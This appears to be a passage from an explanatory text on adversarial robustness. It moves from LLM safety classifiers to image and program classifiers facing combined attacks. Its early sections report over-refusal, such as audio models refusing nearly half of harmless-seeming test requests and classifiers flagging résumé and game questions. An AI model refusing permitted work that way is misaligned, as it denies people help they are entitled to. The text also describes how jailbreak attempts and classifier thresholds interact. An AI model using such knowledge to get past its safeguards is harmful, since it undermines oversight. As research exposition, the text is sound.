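| System | Traffic refused | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Serious failures per million attempts |
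|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 0.073% | 100 | 18.7 |
| Prompt and answer checked together | 0.038% | 150 | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Checking the answer together with the prompt made the system more robust and halved the refusal rate. Some answers look harmful only when read with the prompt, so a classifier that reads the answer alone may receive the same text from a harmless conversation and a harmful one. This is the same problem as with the ransomware and the zip tool, and more information about the input removes it.

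The final system saves computation by checking most conversations only briefly. It first applies a simple formula to internal values that the guarded model has already calculated, which adds almost no computation, and then passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. The first stage can be allowed to flag many harmless conversations because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

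Cunningham and colleagues contrast their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper by Sharma and colleagues. The new techniques explain only a small part of this difference, because Cunningham and colleagues' version of the earlier system had a refusal rate of just 0.073%. They set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, whereas Sharma and colleagues allowed up to half a percentage point of additional refusals on longer WildChat conversations.

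The 0.05% includes any harmful conversations the classifiers would have stopped, so at most one in 2,000 of all conversations was a harmless one they would have stopped. The computing figures in the table are relative to the earlier classifiers, not to Claude itself. If those classifiers still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the final system would add less than 1%, but both the classifiers and the models they guard have changed since then.

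Safety classifiers also mistakenly flag conversations that have nothing to do with weapons. *Clio* (2024), a study of real conversations with Claude, found that the classifiers then in use often flagged requests for résumé help and questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A flag did not necessarily lead to a refusal.

### Tests of over-refusal

Harmless requests that sound harmful are rare in ordinary traffic, so researchers collect them in special tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six models and found the classic text tests for over-refusal close to saturated, which presumably means the models now answer nearly all the prompts in those tests.

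Models that process sound do much worse. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test with spoken or recorded requests that only seem harmful, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. The background often shows that a request is harmless, but the models made little use of it. Adding a written description of the background lowered every model's average refusal rate, so the models had been refusing some requests that they answered when given the same information as text.

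These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's figures for production traffic. A model that refuses half the prompts in such a test may still refuse in very few ordinary conversations.

### When a model judges the meaning

If "asks for the same thing" were an exact relation between prompts, it would be an equivalence relation, and each equivalence class would contain all the wordings of one request. If every wording of a request also deserved the same decision, the best robust classifier would answer every harmless request and refuse every harmful one, so there would be no unavoidable loss of clean accuracy.

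In practice, a language model has to approximate this relation. Sharma and colleagues used language models to produce the rewordings for training and to judge whether an answer contained harmful information. These judgements can form chains, as near-synonyms do. Each rewording may drop a detail too small to change the judgement, until a request for dangerous instructions has become a question about school chemistry. If all connected prompts were treated as the same, the model would have to either refuse the school question or answer the dangerous one.

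This also affects how robustness is measured. Some of the most successful submissions in Sharma and colleagues' tests had changed what the question asked, and the automated judge could not reliably distinguish general knowledge from usable instructions. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the high-scoring answers were much less helpful than those of an unguarded model. Some apparent failures of the defence therefore probably came from pairs that do not belong in the attack relation.

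The analysis of one-sided attackers fits better in one respect, since people with harmless requests have no reason to make them look harmful. A conflict then arises only if someone can reword a harmful request into a prompt that harmless users also send. Answering such a prompt is the most accurate decision if most of its senders are harmless. But even when only one sender in 10,000 is harmful, refusing is better if helping that person does more than 9,999 times as much damage as turning away one harmless user.

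Clean accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it does not measure what developers of these systems want. Sharma and colleagues set limits on wrongful refusals, then chose the thresholds that blocked the most attacks within those limits. The refusal rates of such systems therefore depend partly on how many refusals their developers decided to accept.

One result for one-sided attacks also applies to text, without any need to judge meaning. The classifier that checks an answer updates its score as the text appears and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. Nothing the model would have written afterwards can reverse this, just as adding calls cannot hide a program from a monotone malware detector. However, the guarantee covers only text added after the flagged passage, because earlier text can change every score that follows. Stopping at the threshold also means that a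 single mistaken score can cut off a harmless answer. To make this less likely, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of neighbouring tokens, so one suspicious word is usually not enough to stop an answer.

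## Defending against several attack types at once

An attacker may tilt an image, recolour it or add faint noise, and a defence against one of these often does little against the others. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against small pixel changes. The network classified 71% of images correctly under those changes, but only 9% when the attacker rotated and shifted the images. How much accuracy a network loses by resisting both types of attack depends on whether the attacker has to pick one or can combine them.

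### Choosing one attack or combining them

Let $N_1(x)$ and $N_2(x)$ be the reachable sets of $x$ under two types of attack. An attacker who picks one type for each input can reach everything in $N_1(x) \cup N_2(x)$. An attacker who combines them can also apply one type to the result of the other, and so may reach inputs in neither set.

It matters whether an attacker can combine attacks or must pick one, even if each attack by itself is symmetric and transitive. Suppose every program contains either a for-loop or a while-loop and prints with either `printf` or `cout`. One attack rewrites the loop and the other rewrites the printing command, so each divides the four possible programs into two groups of two. An attacker who must pick one attack can turn for/`printf` into while/`printf` or for/`cout`, but not into while/`cout`, which takes both changes. The union of the two relations is therefore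 symmetric but not transitive. If the attacker can combine the changes, all four programs form a single group.

Now let Ann write only for/`printf` and Ben only while/`cout`, equally often. The other two programs occur only as the result of an attack.

| What the attacker can rewrite | Highest robust accuracy | Best clean accuracy compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | 1 | 1 |
| Printing commands | 1 | 1 |
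| Either one, but not both | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Defending against either attack alone doesn't reduce clean accuracy, because the classifier can go by the printing command if the attacker rewrites loops, and by the loops if the attacker changes the printing command. If the attacker can make one change or the other, but not both, Ann's and Ben's programs conflict because each can become while/`printf`. But neither can become the other, so a classifier can still label both correctly when nobody has changed them. If the attacker can combine the changes, Ann's program can become Ben's, and defending against this halves clean accuracy.

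### Pixel changes together with rotations and shifts

Tramèr and Boneh adapt the model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones, to prove that images can have the same problem. In their variant, the strong feature $x_0$ is normally distributed with mean $y$ and variance $1/\alpha^2$, where $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$. The $d$ weak features still have mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, with $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$, and all the features lie on a grid, like pixels.

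As before, the pixel attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, which makes the weak features look like those of the other class but hardly affects the strong one. The other attacker rotates and shifts the grid. Because the weak features all have the same distribution, rearranging them does not help the attacker. The attack matters only because it moves the strong feature to one of $N$ positions. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, $N = 7 \times 7 = 49$.

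A defence against pixel changes should therefore rely on the strong feature, while a defence against rotations and shifts should ignore every position the strong feature can occupy and average the remaining weak features. For $\alpha = 2$, $N = 49$ and at least 200 weak features, the first classifier has an error of at most 8% under the pixel attack, and the second at most 5% under rotations and shifts. But Tramèr and Boneh estimate from 100,000 random samples that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% over the two attacks. They prove that this average is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

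The reason is easiest to see in a simpler result from the same paper, which replaces rotations with an attack limited in the l1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes. Here the strong feature is always exactly $+1$ or $-1$, and an l1 budget of 2 is enough to reverse it. Consider an input whose strong feature indicates $+1$ and whose weak features indicate $-1$. It could be an input from class $+1$ after a pixel attack, or one from class $-1$ after an l1 attack. Both cases produce exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. The same holds with the signs reversed, and therefore

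$$\text{accuracy after the pixel attack} + \text{accuracy after the l1 attack} = 1.$$

No classifier can average more than 50% over the two attacks, which is what a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer.

Rotations and shifts can replace the strong feature, though they can't reverse it. Among 49 positions, some weak feature will often happen to have about the value the strong feature would have in the other class. The attacker moves that weak feature into the strong feature's place and hides the strong feature among the weak ones. The more positions there are, the harder this is to detect.

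The theorem limits robust accuracy but not clean accuracy. Consider a classifier that answers $-1$ only if the strong feature and the weak features both indicate $-1$. In the numerical case with 200 weak features, it correctly classifies about 97% of clean inputs and just under half of those altered by either attack. As with Ann's and Ben's programs, an attacker who has to choose between attacks can make robustness nearly impossible while leaving clean accuracy high.

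### Splitting the budget

An attacker can also use part of each budget, for example a small rotation followed by fainter noise. Against a linear classifier, combining two norm-limited attacks this way is no more effective than using the stronger one at full budget. Using two thirds of one budget and one third of the other changes the classifier's score by a weighted average of the changes from the two full attacks, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

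A nonlinear classifier can resist both full attacks and still fail against a mixture. In another of Tramèr and Boneh's examples, $x_0$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and has the right sign 97.7% of the time. The attacker can either change every feature by up to $1.5\eta$ or spend an l1 budget of 3. With $\alpha = 2$ and at least 200 weak features, the classifier

$$f(x) = \text{sign}\Big(3\,\text{sign}(x_0) + \frac{2}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i\Big)$$

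has a clean accuracy of about 99% and a robust accuracy of at least 65% against an attacker who picks one attack. It uses only the sign of $x_0$, so pushing $x_0$ further than zero wastes the l1 budget.

The attacker can now combine a third of the l1 budget with two thirds of the pixel budget. An l1 change of 1 sets $x_0$ to zero, and a change of $\eta$ to each weak feature sets its mean to zero. Inputs from the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can be right more than half the time.

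### Training against two attacks

Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training in two ways. One trains on the attacked versions from all attack types, and the other trains only on the version with the highest loss. The table shows the results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, in percent. The attacker could change pixels by up to 4/255, or rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to 3 pixels.

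| Training | Clean | Pixel changes | Rotations and shifts | Attacker picks either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.7 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Pixel changes | 92.0 | 71.0 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Rotations and shifts | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 |
| Both, all versions | 93.6 | 67.8 | 78.2 | 65.2 |
| Both, worst version | 93.1 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 65.7 |

Training against both attacks did not lower clean accuracy further than training against pixel changes alone. Clean accuracy may have been higher, but Tramèr and Boneh tested on only 1,000 images, so a difference of one point could be chance. The loss was in robustness. A network that matched each specialist could reach up to 71.0% accuracy against an attacker who picks either attack, but the best network reached 65.7%. The results for pixel changes and l1 changes were similar, with a clean accuracy of 91.2% and a robust accuracy of 61.1% out of a possible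 66.2%.

At least some of this shortfall seems to come from how the networks learn. Those trained against both attacks reached 100% accuracy on the training images and failed only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh also describe a simple classifier that sends images with the black edges left by a rotation or shift to the network trained on rotations, and all others to the network trained on pixel changes. It would average about 77% over the two attacks, compared with 73% for the better of the jointly trained networks. However, an attacker could easily defeat it by combining the two attacks, because a slight rotation would send the image to the network trained on rotations, which has no resistance to pixel changes.

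Combined attacks also lowered the accuracy of the jointly trained networks. When the attacker could split the budget between pixel changes and rotations, the best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, and an MNIST network's fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Splitting the budget between pixel changes and l1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. This roughly fits the result for linear classifiers, since neural networks are often close to linear near an image.

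The worst results came from MNIST, where Tramèr and Boneh trained against l-infinity, l1 and l2 changes together. Separate networks for each type reached 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% respectively, but the best joint network reached only 52.4% against an attacker who could pick any of the three. Its clean accuracy was 97.2% instead of 99.4%. This is partly due to gradient masking, where a network's gradients don't show which changes would mislead it. To resist l-infinity changes of up to 0.3, the networks learn to ignore pixel values below 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so a small change to them has no effect and the gradient is zero. An l1 or l2 attacker can raise a few pixels far above 0.3, but a gradient-based search doesn't identify which ones to raise. The network trained on l-infinity changes was 66.9% accurate under a gradient-based l1 attack but only 15.0% accurate under one that doesn't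 use gradients. Joint training relied on gradient-based attacks, so it favoured networks whose weaknesses those attacks missed.

Changing the architecture had not solved the problem either. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) mentions an MNIST classifier that Schott and colleagues built from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its inputs. According to Tramèr and Boneh, each version resisted either l-infinity or l2 changes well, but not both. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) found that alternating between attack types during training was critical for balancing them. Its best method did worse than specialised networks in every setting except one combination of pixel changes with rotations and shifts.

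### Rotations of any size

Clean accuracy can fall much further when the rotations are larger. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) studied rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction, chosen at random instead of by an attacker. The table shows their results for VGG16, a 16-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with a pixel limit of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Pixel attack | Random rotation |
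|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.9 | about 0 | 34.0 |
| Random rotations | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| Pixel attacks | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Pixel attacks on rotated images | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Rotations, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

Training on rotations lowered clean accuracy by 8 points and training on pixel attacks by 13, but training on both together lowered it by 38. Training on one after the other didn't help, because the second round of training undid the robustness gained in the first. A network trained on pixel attacks and then on rotations had no pixel robustness left.

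The last row shows the best version of the paper's method. It starts with a network trained on rotations, then trains it on pixel attacks against rotated images, raising the rotation range from 120 to 180 degrees and the pixel limit from 2/255 to 8/255 in three steps. This recovered 12 points of clean accuracy and improved both kinds of robustness, so at least those 12 points had been lost because of how the network was trained.

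Kamath and colleagues found the same trade-off on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Random rotations changed the networks' predictions more often as the limit on pixel changes in training was raised. Pixel robustness also fell as networks were trained on larger rotations, although these networks had little to lose because they had no adversarial training.

*Can we have it all?* also gives a theoretical model. In it, a strong feature matches the label with probability $p$, and the means of the weak features follow a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs, multiplied by the label. A rotation moves this pattern but leaves the strong feature in place, like the centre pixel of an image. According to the paper's supplement, the pixel attacker can change each feature by up to $4/\sqrt{d}$, which is enough to reverse the sign of any weak feature's mean. The attacker can therefore make the weak features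 look like those of a rotated input from the other class.

Kamath and colleagues prove that accuracy on rotated inputs is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the error under pixel attack. This says little by itself, because no classifier's error under pixel attack is below $1-p$ and the bound is therefore never below $p$. But the same argument also works with the two exchanged:

$$\text{accuracy under pixel attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{error on rotated inputs}.$$

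This is the bound from the model by Tsipras and colleagues, with rotated inputs in place of untouched ones. As in that model, a classifier that uses only the strong feature has accuracy $p$ in both cases if $d$ is large enough. The conflict is therefore much milder than in Tramèr and Boneh's model, where shifting the image hides the strong feature.

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) explores the opposite possibility, that building rotational symmetry into a network makes it more robust to pixel changes even without adversarial training. The paper argues that pixel attacks often break the symmetries of natural images, so a network with these symmetries built in may be less sensitive to the attacks.

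Exact invariance, at least, does not have to make pixel attacks worse. Let $T$ be a quarter turn or a mirror reflection, which only rearranges the pixels, and let $f$ give the same answer before and after $T$ for every image. If an attacker turns an image $x$ and then adds a pixel change $\delta$, the classifier's answer is

$$f(Tx + \delta) = f\big(T(x + T^{-1}\delta)\big) = f(x + T^{-1}\delta).$$

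The change $T^{-1}\delta$ is the same size as $\delta$, so the attacker could have achieved the same result without rotating the image, and combining the two attacks gains nothing. This argument doesn't apply to networks trained on rotated images, because they are only approximately invariant, but normalisation can make a classifier exactly invariant.

### Hue shifts and the limits of normalising

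Wang, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Against Relational Adversary*, tested this approach on hue, a colour's position on the colour circle. The attacker adds the same amount to every pixel's hue, leaving saturation and brightness unchanged. Most images remain recognisable. Apart from rounding, the attacker can reverse any shift, and two shifts in a row amount to a single shift, so all the hue-shifted versions of an image form an equivalence class. The defence represents each class by the version whose top-left pixel has a fixed hue.

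The researchers trained 32-layer networks on CIFAR-10. The attacker first changed the pixels by up to 4/255, using three steps of projected gradient descent, then tried 20 evenly spaced hue shifts. The results are averages over five splits of the data.

| Training | Clean | Pixel changes and hue shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attacks only | 78.6% | 28.5% |
| Pixel attacks and hue shifts | 73.7% | 50.0% |
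| Normalised hue, then pixel attacks | 73.4% | 54.9% |

Resisting hue shifts lowered clean accuracy by about five points with either method, but normalisation gave almost five points more robust accuracy than the other method. Most of the clean loss probably comes from the difficulty of learning to rely less on colour. Colour helps a network recognise a frog, but a photograph of a frog still shows a frog after its hue is shifted. The pixel attack was weak, with half the usual limit and only three steps, so the robust accuracies can't be compared with those in the RobustBench ranking.

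The malware detector by Wang and colleagues follows the same rule of normalising the reversible changes and training against the rest. Normalising first keeps the training search small, whereas Tramèr and Boneh's joint training needs more computation with every attack type added.

The earlier theorem showed that normalising reversible changes preserves the highest robust accuracy. It assumes a transitive attack relation, and small pixel changes aren't transitive. But the proof only requires that an attacker who can produce an input $z$ can also produce its representative. This is true if the attacker can make any reversible change as the final step. For example, an attacker who can choose any hue after changing the pixels can choose the one that the normaliser uses.

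Normalising can lower the highest possible robust accuracy if the attacker has to pick one type of change. Suppose one attack can turn $a$ into $b$ and $c$ into $d$, the other can turn $b$ into $c$, and all three changes are reversible. Only $a$ and $d$ occur naturally, equally often and with different labels. The attacker can turn $a$ only into $b$ and $d$ only into $c$, so a classifier can always be right by giving $b$ the same label as $a$ and $c$ the same label as $d$. If the defender normalises the second type of change, $b$ and $c$ become the same input. The attacker can then turn both $a$ and $d$ into that input, so the highest robust accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5.

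The remaining attack may also interfere with the normaliser. Suppose the top-left pixel is almost grey but has a green hue, with red, green and blue values of 100, 102 and 100 out of 255. Changing these values to 104, 98 and 98 stays within the limit of 4/255 but makes the hue red. Every colour in the normalised image then moves a third of the way around the colour circle. An attacker who targets this pixel might lower the normalised network's accuracy below 54.9%. The malware normaliser doesn't have this weakness, because adding a call to a program never changes which group its other calls belong to.
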